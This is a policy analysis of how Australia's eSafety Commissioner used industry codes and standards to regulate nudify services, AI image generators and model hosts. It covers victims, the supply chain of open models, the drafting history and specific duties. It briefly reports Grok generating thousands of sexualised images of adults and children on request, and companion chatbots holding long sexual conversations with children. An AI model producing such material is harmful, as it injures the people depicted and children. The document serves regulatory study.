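# Industry Codes Backed by a Regulator as a Control on Harmful Generative AI

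## Abusive image generators and the ways of regulating them

A nudify service is an app or website that uses AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. The user uploads a picture, often one that the victim or the victim's school posted online, and gets the altered version back within minutes. The user needs no image-editing skills, and the person in the photo usually knows nothing about it.

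Some companies have promised to keep their products from generating abusive images, and some legislatures have banned the tools that do. Australia chose co-regulation, in which industry drafts rules and a public regulator approves and enforces them under a statute. The regulator is the eSafety Commissioner ("eSafety" here means both the Commissioner and the Commissioner's office). Australia's rules reached AI services and the hosts of AI models in December 2024, and eSafety enforced them against nudify services in 2025 and 2026. In November 2026 Parliament passed a law to replace them. The record is short, but it runs from start to finish, unlike that of most attempts to regulate generative AI.

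### The people in the images

Most of the victims are women and girls. Earlier research dealt largely with celebrities, but that picture of the victims now looks out of date. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 sexual images and videos of real people that users of an anonymous message board had made with AI. Of the targets, 55.8% were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of that increase probably comes from the choice of sources, because the earlier studies covered dedicated nudification platforms and public collections of models, where celebrities may well draw more traffic than on a message board. Still, the figure fits what schools have been reporting.

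In September 2025 eSafety sent a formal warning to a British company that ran two of the world's most visited nudify websites, which about 100,000 Australians visited each month. A formal warning is a written notice that a provider has broken a code or standard. eSafety had found that school students were using the sites to make explicit fakes of their classmates, and that the company's marketing included an option for images of schoolgirls. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said such abuse was "erupting across Australian schools almost weekly".

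eSafety's *Deepfake damage in schools*, an advisory for parents and teachers, describes students who found themselves in fake nude photos or videos, others who received such images of their peers, and adults who did not know how to respond. Delaney (2026), in *No ID. No consent check. No questions*, reported on a 14-year-old whose classmates had made an explicit fake video from a real photo of her and passed it around in class. According to the mother of one of her friends, the school did nothing until the police came to question the boys.

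It is harder to say how common this is. eSafety reported in 2025 that people under 18 had sent it more than twice as many reports of digitally altered images in eighteen months as in the previous seven years, and that four in five of those reports involved the targeting of females. Delaney obtained a later count of 139 valid complaints from people of all ages in 2025–26, up from 52 the year before. Complaints and the 100,000 visits a month measure different things, and many victims never report or never learn that an image exists. Complaints may have risen because there is more abuse or because more people know where to complain.

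### From open model to paying customer

The website a student opens is the last part of a longer chain of technologies. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) drew on more than a hundred sources to map this chain in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, sorting the technologies into eleven categories, from training data to payment processors.

An abusive image generator often starts as an open image model. An image model is a neural network that has learned from a very large collection of pictures to produce new ones, and it is open when its developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. After that, the developer cannot withdraw the model or see what people do with it. Someone else then fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further on a narrow set of pictures, such as pornography or photos of one particular woman, to create a variant that is good at producing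 similar pictures. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 downloadable variants for making deepfakes, most of them sexual. On the message board that Cui and colleagues studied, one family of open image models accounted for 42.7% of the images, and one open video model accounted for 66.5% of the videos.

These variants need a host. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes platforms where users upload AI models and others download them or, on some platforms, run them in the browser. Moderating models is harder than moderating photos, which a moderator can judge by looking at them. A model can contain objectionable content from its training data, but it is also a tool, and its maker may not have intended any abuse. The paper's opening example is a text model from 2022 whose creator had trained it on posts from an extremist forum. Hugging Face, the most widely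 used host, had no content policy that covered it. The chief executive first proposed to leave it up with more disclaimers and fewer convenient features, and the staff later blocked it. One user objected that "a model is a tool". Hosts still have to answer that argument, because an illustrator and an abuser can use the same base model. Gorwa and Veale concluded that the hosts were working in a regulatory vacuum, and Australia's rules of December 2024 were an early attempt to fill part of it.

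When one host removes an image model, copies can remain available elsewhere. In April 2025, a host specialising in image models banned those depicting real people. Users who had already downloaded more than 5,000 of them uploaded them to another host. Displacement, in which users move to another tool when they lose access to one, is the main reason to doubt any rule that acts on one service at a time.

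Most of the students in the school cases probably used a website or app that let them upload an image to a model running on someone else's computers. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, counted nearly 200 programs that let people without technical knowledge make such images. General-purpose products can also make them. In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced thousands of sexualised images of adults and children at the request of users of the social network X. X then limited the chatbot to paying subscribers, but journalists found that other people could still use the underlying model through its other interfaces.

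Nobody outside the business seems to know which models the commercial nudify services run. Ding and colleagues found no study of the question, and the operators disclose only that they use generative AI. If the services run copies of open models, stricter rules for model hosts will have little effect on existing services, because an operator with a copy no longer needs the host.

Customers reach these tools largely through well-known companies that run gatekeeper services, such as app stores and search engines. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could edit a photo to show a person undressed or in a bikini. People had downloaded these apps 705 million times. The group counted apps by what they could do, so many of the downloads must have come from people who wanted an ordinary photo editor. Both companies removed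 dozens of the apps after press coverage. In 2025, 47 American state attorneys general asked the main search engines to stop sending customers to such tools and, separately, asked the main payment companies to stop handling payments for them. Social media advertising and referral links also bring in visitors. The research firm Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in September 2023.

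The websites also rely on other suppliers. An audit of 85 nudify sites found that Amazon and Cloudflare supplied hosting or content delivery to 62 of them. In May 2025 the best-known site for deepfake pornography, with more than 650,000 users, shut down after a service provider permanently cut it off. But a person who already has an open model and a variant on a home computer needs none of these companies, so pressure on gatekeepers will not reach them.

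### Five kinds of rule

Rules against these tools differ in who writes them, who can enforce them and what happens to a company that breaks them.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who can enforce it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company | No public authority | Criticism, perhaps lost business |
| Industry code | Industry associations, subject to the regulator's approval | The regulator | A formal warning or an order to comply; a penalty only for disobeying the order |
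| Industry standard | The regulator, typically after industry's own draft has failed | The regulator | A formal warning, or a civil penalty without any prior order |
| Regulator-written code | The regulator, from the start | The regulator, through a duty in a statute | The company must show that it met the duty in another way, or face a penalty under the statute |
| Statutory ban | The legislature | Regulators, prosecutors or private claimants, depending on the law | Fines, prosecution or a lawsuit |

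The three middle rows distinguish between codes and standards, which everyday usage treats as near synonyms. The definitions of industry code and industry standard follow Australian law. The clearest example of a regulator-written code is British. Under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023, a different statute from the Australian one, the communications regulator Ofcom writes codes of practice. A company that follows them counts as having met its legal duties, but it may use other measures if those also meet the duties.

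Laws banning the tools themselves are still fairly rare. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 American state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly addressed technology companies or the technology. The great majority of the others addressed the individuals who make or share the images. In May 2026, Minnesota went further and prohibited anyone who controls a website or app from letting users nudify pictures with it.

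The table runs roughly from less to more binding on paper, but that order may not hold in practice. A ban that no one can enforce against an anonymous operator abroad could easily achieve less than a code that two app stores obey.

### Australia's Online Safety Act

Australia's codes and standards rest on the Australian Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2021* (2021), which received assent on 23 July 2021 and took effect on 23 January 2022. Much of the Act deals with individual pieces of material. eSafety takes complaints about the bullying of children, the abuse of adults and intimate images that someone has shared without consent, and it can order services to remove the material. A separate part, the online content scheme, works with classes of material. Class 1 is the most serious and includes child sexual abuse and terrorist content. Class 2 includes pornography that adults may lawfully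 see. The codes and standards belong to this scheme, and they apply to eight sections of the industry:

- social media services
- messaging and similar services, which the Act calls relevant electronic services
- other apps and websites, which it calls designated internet services
- search engines
- app stores
- hosting services
- internet providers
- the makers and sellers of equipment

The Australian Parliament stated in section 137 that it intended industry bodies to develop the codes. eSafety has to ask them for a draft first, and can generally write a standard only if industry fails to produce an adequate code. A company that breaks a registered code faces a penalty only if eSafety directs it to comply and it disobeys, whereas a company that breaks a standard is liable at once. The maximum in both cases is 30,000 penalty units. At the 2025 value of A$330 a unit, and with the fivefold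 multiplier that Australian law applies to companies, that comes to A$49.5 million, the figure eSafety quotes in its announcements. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the Act protects people who use a service from Australia whether or not the provider has any presence there, which is how eSafety could warn a British company.

According to eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*, eSafety registered the first codes in June and September 2023, and two standards took effect on 22 December 2024. One of the standards covers apps and websites, including some AI services and model hosts. Nine more codes, which eSafety's *Industry regulation* describes as measures to keep under-18s from pornography and other harmful material, came fully into force in March 2026. Because all these instruments regulate classes of material, they address the harm imperfectly. A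 woman whose colleague posts a fake nude of her can ask eSafety to have it removed, but the rules eSafety has used against the tools themselves exist to prevent child abuse material and to keep pornography away from children.

Australia is the main case because a single regulator, eSafety, has used both codes and standards against nudify services and has published visitor numbers for some of them. According to Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026), the new Digital Duty of Care takes effect in a year, replaces the codes and carries fines of up to 5% of global revenue. Under a part of the law already in force, eSafety can order the removal or blocking of apps and sites that people mainly use to make fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. Changes in access from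 December 2026 onwards may therefore be due as much to the new powers as to the codes.

### What would count as success

Any of these rules succeeds if fewer people have working access to the tools because of it. Working access means being able to find a tool, open it and get an image out of it. When the British company withdrew its services from Australia in November 2025, as eSafety announced, Australians lost those services. Whether fewer of them could make a fake nude depends on how many switched to another service.

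Partial success would still be worth having. In eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*, the Commissioner argues for making the tools harder to access and harder to profit from. These obstacles probably matter most in the school cases, where a 14-year-old uses whatever is free and easy to find, and least for an adult with an open model and some patience.

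It is harder to show that a rule caused a change in access. Nudify services also disappear because an app store reacts to bad press, a supplier cuts them off or another government acts. Meanwhile the models keep getting better and cheaper, so access could grow even if the rule was helping. The best available way to estimate what would have happened without the rule would be to compare total monthly Australian traffic to all such services with the same figures for a similar country that had no such rules. eSafety's announcements mostly give visits to the particular services it acted against, and no count of visits includes people who run an open model at home.

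## How an industry code is drafted, registered or replaced

The Online Safety Act separates drafting a code from approving it, but in practice the two jobs overlap a good deal. The arrangement failed for Australia's main rule on AI services, the industry standard for apps and websites that took effect in December 2024 (the 2024 Standard). eSafety wrote that standard itself after industry's draft failed over cloud storage.

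### From request to registration

The formal procedure starts with a notice under section 141. eSafety picks an association that it accepts as representing one of the eight sections of the industry, lists the matters it wants a code to cover, and gives the association at least 120 days. The association publishes a draft and takes comments from the public and from companies in that section for at least 30 days. It also has to consult eSafety.

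eSafety writes none of the code and cannot amend it, but it can tell the drafters beforehand what it hopes to see. According to eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes*, it published a paper with 11 policy positions in September 2021, seven months before the first formal request. eSafety's *Industry codes to protect Australians from online harms a key step closer* announced that request together with detailed comments on the latest industry draft, so the associations had started well before the clock did.

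eSafety then tests the draft under section 140. On every matter of substantial relevance to the community, the code has to provide "appropriate community safeguards". The legal condition is only that the Commissioner is satisfied that it does, which leaves wide room for judgement. A draft can be good on most matters and still fail because of one.

If a draft code passes, eSafety may add it to a public register, and registered codes have taken effect six months later. If a draft falls short, section 145 allows eSafety to write a standard. It doesn't have to wait for a final version, because a draft without appropriate safeguards or a missed interim target is enough. So far, it has always sent the associations its preliminary views first and invited them to try again. Before making a standard, eSafety must publish its own draft and take comments for at least 30 days.

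Outside checks on codes and standards are uneven. Parliament can disallow a standard but not an industry code, as eSafety explained in a statement on the procedure. eSafety's *Inquiry into the Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025), a submission to a Senate committee, adds that the Administrative Review Tribunal can review a refusal to register a code but not a registration. An industry association can therefore seek review if eSafety rejects its code as inadequate, but a parent who thinks a registered code is too lenient cannot.

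Codes are harder to update than standards. To change a code, industry has to write a whole replacement and, unless the changes are minor, consult on it again. If eSafety finds a registered code deficient, it can impose a standard only once the code has been registered for 180 days and the industry association has failed to fix it when asked. eSafety can vary a standard after 30 days of consultation. This difference is a good argument for using standards to regulate image generators.

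### The first phase, 2022 to 2024

On 11 April 2022 eSafety sent notices to six industry associations, among them the Digital Industry Group (DIGI), whose members include Google. The notices covered all eight sections of the industry and the most serious material. eSafety moved the deadline once, and the associations submitted their drafts on 18 November.

On 9 February 2023 the Commissioner told the associations that all the drafts were unlikely to meet the test for registration. In the letter on apps and websites, Inman Grant (2023) added that she intended to write a standard for any section of the industry whose code she refused. The associations resubmitted the drafts on 31 March. eSafety accepted five codes, for social media, app stores, hosting, internet providers and equipment. It refused the codes for messaging and for apps and websites, and postponed its decision on the code for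 search engines.

eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for refusing the apps and websites code is quite specific. The draft sorted services into three tiers by risk. Only the top tier had to look for known child abuse material, and the bottom tier had no duties at all unless a service added a feature that raised its risk. eSafety accepted the idea of tiers. What it objected to was the treatment of online file and photo storage, which the draft placed outside the tiers and exempted from any duty to detect known abuse material. The associations had declined to add one, citing privacy and differences between services. eSafety answered that hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of a file with those of images that experts have already verified as abuse, does not involve reading anyone's files. A second objection was that storage companies that considered themselves unable to review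 users' files would not have had to enforce their own policies. eSafety quoted the Commissioner calling such basic requirements "non-negotiable".

Generative AI played almost no part in the draft or its refusal. The draft had no category for AI services, and deepfakes appear only once in the reasons for refusal, as something future detection tools might catch.

After the refusal, which came six months after ChatGPT's release, eSafety took over the drafting. Medianet (2023) reported that the draft standard eSafety published in November 2023 covered synthetic abuse material made with generative AI and open-source software. The draft also had separate categories for high impact generative AI services, which can generate the most serious material, and for platforms that distribute AI models. DIGI (2024), one of the former drafters, sent in a 50-page submission. Stability AI (2024), the company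 behind the open image model Stable Diffusion, concentrated on the AI categories and asked for a more accurate account of the AI supply chain. According to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), 51 written submissions came in on this standard and a parallel one for messaging. eSafety registered both on 21 June 2024.

The 2024 Standard is therefore weak evidence of how well industry drafts rules for AI. Industry's version would have left nudify services and model hosts without any rule aimed at them, but eSafety had not made covering AI a condition of registering that code, so nobody knows what the associations would have written if it had.

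eSafety asked for changes to the search engine code because of generative AI, though it had not yet registered the code and so was not reopening it. According to eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) on the search code, it reserved its decision on 31 May because the draft did not deal with the recently announced integration of generative AI into search engines. The associations sent a new version on 6 July and another on 14 August, and eSafety registered the code on 12 September. In eSafety's *Search engines will need to take steps to tackle child sexual abuse*, the Commissioner said the original code "would have been out of date before it commenced".

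The delay was about three months, which is short for this process. The new duties are fairly general. Companies must mostly take "appropriate steps" to keep AI features from returning abuse material and to reduce the risks of synthetic content. Timing doesn't fully excuse the original omission, because Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, seven weeks before the associations submitted the draft.

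### The second phase, 2024 to 2026

The second phase produced the nine codes for under-18s, known as the age-restricted material codes. eSafety requested them on 1 July 2024 and wanted final drafts by 19 December. In the accompanying position paper, eSafety (2024) set 3 October as an interim target and suggested specific measures. On 13 December, it extended the final deadline to 28 February 2025, after the associations asked for more time to take account of other new rules, including Australia's minimum age for social media.

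Drafts arrived in February and March. In April the Commissioner wrote that none of them met the test and set a 20 May deadline for better ones, according to eSafety's account of the negotiations. In June eSafety accepted three, for search engines, hosting and internet providers. It wanted more from the other six, particularly on AI companion chatbots, which hold personal and sometimes sexual conversations with their users. The Commissioner cited anecdotal reports from school nurses of children as young as 10 spending up to five hours a day with chatbots, and said she would write standards if the changes did not satisfy her. Revised drafts arrived in July. On 9 September 2025 eSafety registered all six, including a code for apps and websites that also covers generative AI services.

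These codes are a better test of industry drafting on AI than the 2024 Standard. eSafety told the Senate committee that the first drafts had not covered harms from AI companions, and that the associations addressed them only after the Commissioner raised concerns. Companion chatbots had been on sale for years by then, so the drafters should have anticipated those harms.

### Eighteen to thirty-two months

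The dates below come from eSafety's register and its Senate submission. The last column gives the time from the formal request to the day the instrument took effect.

| Instrument | Requested | Registered | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five first-phase codes | 11 April 2022 | 16 June 2023 | 16 December 2023 | 20 months |
| First-phase search engine code | 11 April 2022 | 12 September 2023 | 12 March 2024 | 23 months |
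| 2024 Standard | 11 April 2022 | 21 June 2024 | 22 December 2024 | 32 months |
| Three age-restricted material codes | 1 July 2024 | June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 18 months |
| Six age-restricted material codes | 1 July 2024 | 9 September 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 20 months |

Parliament had hoped for a much faster process. Under section 137, eSafety was to make reasonable efforts to have codes registered within six months of the law taking effect, by July 2022, and standards within twelve. eSafety could not realistically meet the first target because it sent the notices in April 2022 and had to allow at least 120 days, which made 9 August the earliest deadline it could set.

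If anything, the table understates how long the process took, because drafting began before the formal request and some duties started later than the codes that contain them. Search engines had until 27 June 2026 to introduce age assurance (checks or estimates of a user's age), and app stores had until 9 September 2026, more than 26 months after the request.

AI companies released new products while the associations were still drafting the codes. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, four months after the first request. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, twelve days after the associations submitted their first drafts. By the time the 2024 Standard took effect, Stable Diffusion had been in circulation for 28 months, and regulating hosts could not remove the copies people already had.

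The dates don't really support blaming industry drafting for the delay. Of the 32 months behind the 2024 Standard, the associations' drafting and eSafety's review took nearly 14. After that negotiation failed, eSafety spent nearly 13 months preparing and consulting on its own text, and the rules applied six months later. Britain, where the regulator writes the codes from the start, was not obviously quicker. Its requirement of effective age checks for online pornography applied from 25 July 2025, 21 months after its Online Safety Act became law, though the comparison is rough because the starting points differ. Much of the delay seems to come from consultation and lead time, which any binding rule would need.

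### Bargaining when the regulator can write its own rules

A code is attractive to a company because its association chooses the words, eSafety cannot edit them, and a breach does not lead straight to a penalty. A code can also suit the largest firms, since a firm that already follows a practice gives up little when it becomes law, while its competitors have to catch up. In *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, eSafety described the second-phase codes as enshrining measures "already in use by many major services". RNZ (2023) quoted a DIGI spokesperson who similarly welcomed the redrafted search code as "codifying best practices for industry".

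eSafety gets the companies' technical knowledge and a set of rules that industry itself has called feasible, which makes it awkward for a company to plead later that compliance is impossible. It also gets them sooner. The first codes took effect a year before the 2024 Standard did.

The threat of a standard seems to have improved the drafts. In February 2023 eSafety thought none of the eight drafts would pass, but by the end of May it had accepted five. The search associations added AI duties within weeks, and the chatbot measures followed a public warning that standards would come next. By 2025 the associations had reason to believe such warnings, since eSafety had already carried out the threat twice.

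But the threat takes a long time to carry out. After the refusal in May 2023, almost 19 months passed before the 2024 Standard took effect. Until then, apps and websites had no first-phase rules, while social media companies had been under a code for a year. A company that dislikes a requirement may therefore be willing to hold out and lose. The associations did hold out on cloud storage, and perhaps some of their members also preferred a scanning duty that they could blank on the regulator. eSafety has its own reason to accept a mediocre code, because it knows how long a refusal can delay the rules. All nine second-phase codes were registered. That could be because industry gave in to the threat or because eSafety wanted to avoid another long delay, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone.

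### Who should write the rules

Child-safety groups have argued that industry writes weak rules. Ray (2023), writing for the charity ChildFund in *eSafety Commissioner rejects industry draft online safety codes*, reported that several such groups called the first drafts "deeply problematic" and said they offered Australian children less protection than they already had, and less than children in Europe or California. The article gives no example of a protection that the drafts would have removed. Rys Farthing of Reset.Tech, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, welcomed the rejection and said the companies had put profit before children for too long.

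Openness was a problem too. The associations did not publish the drafts that eSafety had found inadequate until 22 February 2023, three months after submitting them. At the time, they were asking for an extension, partly to allow more public consultation, according to InnovationAus' *Industry releases draft online safety codes, reveals eSafety concerns*.

Parents appear to share the suspicion. Rintoul's *Trust in big tech erodes at every level* reported a survey of more than 1,000 parents of school-aged children, only 28% of whom thought technology companies should be responsible for setting their own industry standards. The figure is weaker evidence about co-regulation, because there a regulator can refuse the standards that industry proposes.

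eSafety's reply is that it can and does refuse. When the last second-phase codes passed, the Commissioner said that they showed "how a co-regulatory approach can be successful". The record supports a narrower version of the criticism. Industry's first drafts left out detection in cloud storage, AI in search and companion chatbots, and in each case eSafety had to ask. The registered codes are stronger than the first drafts, but on these points only because the regulator noticed the gap. A harm that neither side thinks of stays out of the code.

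Mark Nottingham, an engineer who works on internet standards, made the opposite complaint. In *A Safer, More Centralised Australian Internet*, Nottingham (2022) pointed out that the law applies an industry code to any "person" who provides the service, including clubs, churches and possibly individuals. The September 2022 draft for apps and websites excused a site from risk assessment only if its purpose was on a short closed list. Nottingham's personal website did not clearly fit, so on a strict reading it would have needed risk assessments and a trust and safety function. The social media draft denied its lowest tier to any service with user profiles or image sharing, which burdened volunteer-run forums. The maximum penalty was then A$111,000. Nottingham did not think anyone intended these results, but said that groups of large companies had written the drafts with large companies in mind,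 and that the costs would push community forums towards Facebook.

eSafety has a partial answer in its explanation of the 2024 Standard, where it says that low-risk services such as business and informational websites have minimal obligations and will notice little effect. That probably takes care of the personal website. It does less for the volunteer forum, which came under the social media code, and none of the stated reasons for refusing the apps and websites code concerned small operators.

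Both complaints can be true of the same draft, since large firms have reason to keep their own duties light and little reason to think about a hobbyist's. Nottingham and the child-safety groups both wanted eSafety to reject the first drafts, and Nottingham also wanted it to make the drafters engage with people outside the big companies. The associations held a public consultation and roundtables in the second phase, but they still wrote the codes, and eSafety described them as representing companies like Google, Microsoft and Yahoo.

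## What the Australian rules require of AI services and model hosts

Australia's main duties for AI services and model hosts are in the eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024). In addition, the age-restricted material codes contain duties meant to keep children away from such material. The Standard applies to a service only so far as the service reaches people in Australia, so an operator abroad can end its duties by blocking users there, as the British nudify company did.

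The classes in the title cover material that Australia's Classification Board would refuse to classify, which makes it illegal to sell, advertise or import. Class 1A covers child sexual exploitation material, material that promotes terrorism, and extreme depictions of crime and violence. Class 1B covers less extreme crime and violence, and drug-related material. The strictest AI duties concern only child sexual exploitation and terrorism. The definition of child sexual exploitation material is wide enough to cover the school cases, because it includes any depiction of a person who is, appears to be or is described as a child, if the depiction would probably offend a reasonable adult, whether or not it shows sexual activity.

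### Which AI services count as high impact

A high impact generative AI service lets users produce material with machine learning models and could produce material that the Board would refuse to classify or material in its X18+ category, which is for films of actual sex between consenting adults. Being able to produce material in the milder R18+ category, which includes simulated sex and strong nudity, does not make a service high impact. eSafety explained that a service able to make X18+ material is more likely to produce class 1 material, but a service able to make some R18+ material is not necessarily more likely to do so. It also noted that the Board had no guidelines for AI-generated images, so providers have to classify them themselves.

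A service stays out of the category if its controls make the risk of producing such material "immaterial". The Standard does not define the word, and the provider is the first to judge whether it applies. The test applies to the service as users receive it, so a company can build a service outside the category on a model that would produce abuse material without the company's filters.

Unless an exempt service fits another predefined category, its provider must still assess the risk that Australians will use it to make, find, share or store class 1 material, and place the service in one of three tiers. Providers in the lowest tier have little to do beyond keeping records, giving eSafety their documents on request, and telling eSafety about new features that significantly raise the risk of high impact material. Providers in every tier must also repeat the assessment before any material change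 that would raise the risk.

This gives companies a good reason to build filters, since filters bring lighter duties. But chatbots can't easily qualify for the exemption, because the Standard covers text as well as pictures, and the material the Board would refuse to classify includes detailed instruction in crime or violence. On a literal reading, a chatbot that turns down every sexual request could still count as high impact if users can coax it into explaining how to commit a violent crime.

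### The duties of AI services

Section 22(3) lists what the provider of a high impact generative AI service must do at a minimum. The provider has to:

- run systems that prevent the AI from producing child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material
- regularly review and test its models for the risk that people will use them to make such material
- adjust the models and add safeguards promptly after each review or test
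- make the AI's outputs distinguishable, for example by embedding a marker of their origin
- show a prominent warning, covering the risks and the criminality, to Australian users who look for child sexual abuse images
- attach links to reporting or support services when Australian users generate material with terms that have known associations with child sexual exploitation
- automatically detect child sexual abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs, and act on it

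The duty to prevent abusive outputs, in section 22(3), is strictly worded. Elsewhere in the Standard, a provider may leave out a detection tool that is not technically feasible or reasonably practicable, but section 22(3) has no such exception. According to a note, some providers lack visibility or control of their models. eSafety gave the example of a company that runs a modified version of someone else's model and cannot change the code or the training data. That company has to rely on the safeguards it controls, which in practice probably means filtering users' inputs and the model's outputs.

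The same note considerably weakens the duty to check training data. If nudify services run copies of open models, as seems likely, their operators did not assemble the training data and cannot inspect it. The developer who assembled it may not run any service that the Standard covers. So the duty matters mainly when one company both trains a model and offers it to the public.

Some of the usual detection tools also work poorly for nudify services. The notes to the section mention hashing, keyword lists and classifiers, which are models that sort images or text into categories. Hashing finds only known abuse images, and the photo a student uploads is an ordinary school portrait. A keyword list doesn't help if the user only clicks a button. That leaves classifiers that estimate whether the person in the photo is under 18, and these will make mistakes near that age. The definition of child sexual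 exploitation material covers anyone who is or appears to be a child, so a fake nude of a 17-year-old who looks 20 still qualifies. An operator that took the duty seriously would have to reject many photos of young adults too.

High impact AI services share some further duties with the riskiest websites. The provider must check for known child abuse images, which can mean checking what users upload. It must also have enough skilled staff and a complaints tool. A service with at least a million monthly users in Australia also has to invest in better safety technology. Since 22 December 2025, when the Standard had been in force for a year, eSafety has been able to demand a compliance report once a year. Neither the provider nor eSafety has to publish the report, so outsiders have no guaranteed way to see how well a service performs on its own tests.

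### The lighter duties of model hosts

A model distribution platform is a service that lets users upload machine learning models and whose purposes include making such models available. eSafety intended the definition to include sites that mainly share code but also host models.

The duties in section 22(3) do not apply to hosts, so a host does not have to test the models it carries or build safeguards into them. This includes hosts that let visitors run a model in the browser, because a note to the definition keeps them out of the high impact category. Oddly, if two websites offered the same image model through the same kind of text box, the one that also accepts uploaded models would have lighter duties. Hosts do have a general duty under section 22(2) to have systems that effectively deter and disrupt attempts to make or share child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material through the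 service, but they can largely choose which systems to use.

The more specific duties concern the host's contract with the people who upload models. Under section 13(3), the host's terms must require uploaders to have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk of anyone using the model to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face later added this requirement to its terms. The terms must also allow the host to restrict or remove a model or close an account. Under section 13(5), a host that becomes aware that an uploader has broken this requirement must enforce its rights in an appropriate way. If the matter reaches court, the host must produce evidence of what it did.

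Section 15(4) applies whether or not anyone has broken the terms. When a host becomes aware that the account holder or a user in Australia has used one of its models to make such material, it must take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model. According to eSafety, this duty covers use of a downloaded model on a person's own computer, as long as the model is still available from the host.

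Both provisions apply only when the host becomes aware of something, and the Standard does not expressly require it to inspect a model before publishing it. The host may become aware through complaints. It must provide a tool for reporting abusive material, including material made with its models, and investigate reports made in good faith. Victims will rarely be able to use the tool well, since a girl who finds a fake nude of herself cannot tell which model produced it. Researchers and police are more likely to know which model was used.

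### What counts as appropriate

Much of what hosts must do depends on what counts as "appropriate". Section 11 lists the factors to consider: how far a measure serves the Standard's aim of improving online safety for Australians, and whether it is proportionate to the risk, given the scale and reach of the service. Where someone has broken the terms of use, the nature of the material and the likely reduction in risk also count. The list is not exhaustive and does not include cost, but eSafety wants providers to give the listed factors the most weight.

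A popular open image model that illustrators use every day has almost certainly also been used to make child abuse material, and a large host probably knows that. Read literally, section 15(4) then requires the host to act on the model, but the action has to be appropriate, which doesn't always mean deleting the model. For a general model, a warning or some limit on access could be proportionate, but for a variant built for abuse it is hard to see how anything short of removal could be. This partly answers the user who objected that "a model is a tool", because under the Standard the host must weigh the harm that restricting a model would prevent, even if the model is a tool.

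The drawback of this flexibility is that a host may learn it chose wrongly only when eSafety objects. Scale and reach could also be misleading. A small site that specialises in abusive variants reaches few Australians, yet nearly every download from it is dangerous, and section 11 gives no method for weighing the small reach against the danger.

### What industry objected to

Industry had objected to parts of this text in draft. eSafety counted about 200 issues in the feedback on the two standards it was preparing. Companies disagreed about the AI categories. Some wanted eSafety to drop them and wait for the government's wider AI reforms, some wanted different wording, and others supported dividing the duties along the supply chain.

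Communications Alliance (2024), a telecommunications industry association that had helped draft the rejected code, argued for waiting because the federal industry department was already leading work on AI across the government. The association feared that eSafety's definitions would clash with that work and with emerging international standards. It also saw no need for special categories, because a consumer AI service could go through the same risk assessment as any other website.

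Its more practical complaint was that companies can't always control the AI they supply. The draft treated any company that made a service available as its provider, although many such companies only pass on someone else's technology. The association gave the example of a business that offers Microsoft's Copilot to its customers but can't modify it. It argued that hosts can choose which models to carry, but after a download they have no contact with the user and can't see what the model produces. It said they therefore could not scan prompts or outputs, answer users' reports, or give them information about eSafety.

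eSafety kept the AI categories and the six-month lead time, which Communications Alliance had wanted to extend to a year or more, but it gave ground on much of the rest. It added the exemption for services whose controls make the risk immaterial. It placed services that supply AI models to businesses in the lowest tier. It also removed some of the hosts' duties, and the final text does not specifically require them to scan prompts or outputs or to tell users about eSafety. Hosts still have to deal with complaints.

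The association was right that a host cannot control a downloaded copy of a model on someone else's computer, but the final text requires the host to act only on the copy it still offers, which is well within its power. The wider claim that the duties on hosts and AI developers were disproportionate is harder to assess, because providers did not supply figures when eSafety asked what complying with the draft standards would cost.

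The largest concession went to the companies that develop models. eSafety limited their obligations "at this stage", while the market developed and the government considered broader rules. It kept the focus on hosts and high-risk consumer services, which it described as consistent with advice from experts on AI and child safety. A company that trains an image model and publishes it for download has no duties under the Standard merely as its developer. If it uploads the model to a host, it has to accept the host's terms, but the host must enforce them. Developers could keep abuse images out of the training data more easily than anyone else, so the Standard is weakest where prevention would reach the most services.

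### What the age-restricted material codes add

The age-restricted material codes deal mostly with material that adults may lawfully see. The code for apps and websites is the eSafety Commissioner's *Schedule 6- Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), although industry associations wrote it. Its definition of a high impact generative AI service closely follows the 2024 Standard and includes the same exemption for immaterial risk. Unlike the Standard's list, its list of restricted material covers online pornography, other high impact sexually explicit material, self-harm material, high impact violence, and instructions for violence. A note confirms that an AI companion chatbot is a high impact generative AI service if it meets the definition.

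For each kind of material, the provider must estimate the risk that Australian children will generate it on the service, and this places the service in a high, moderate or low risk tier. The provider must consider, among other things, the ages of its likely users and how many Australian children hold active accounts. A service that exists mainly to generate one of these kinds of material is automatically in the high risk tier for that material. Model hosts follow a separate list of measures instead of doing this assessment.

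The main consequence is age assurance. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *phase 2 online safety codes*, providers must, where required, introduce reasonable age checks and access controls, which may include verifying age, estimating it from biometric data, or obtaining a parent's consent. An adult who passes the check can still generate the material. The code's risk factors cover the user and the service, but not the person depicted.

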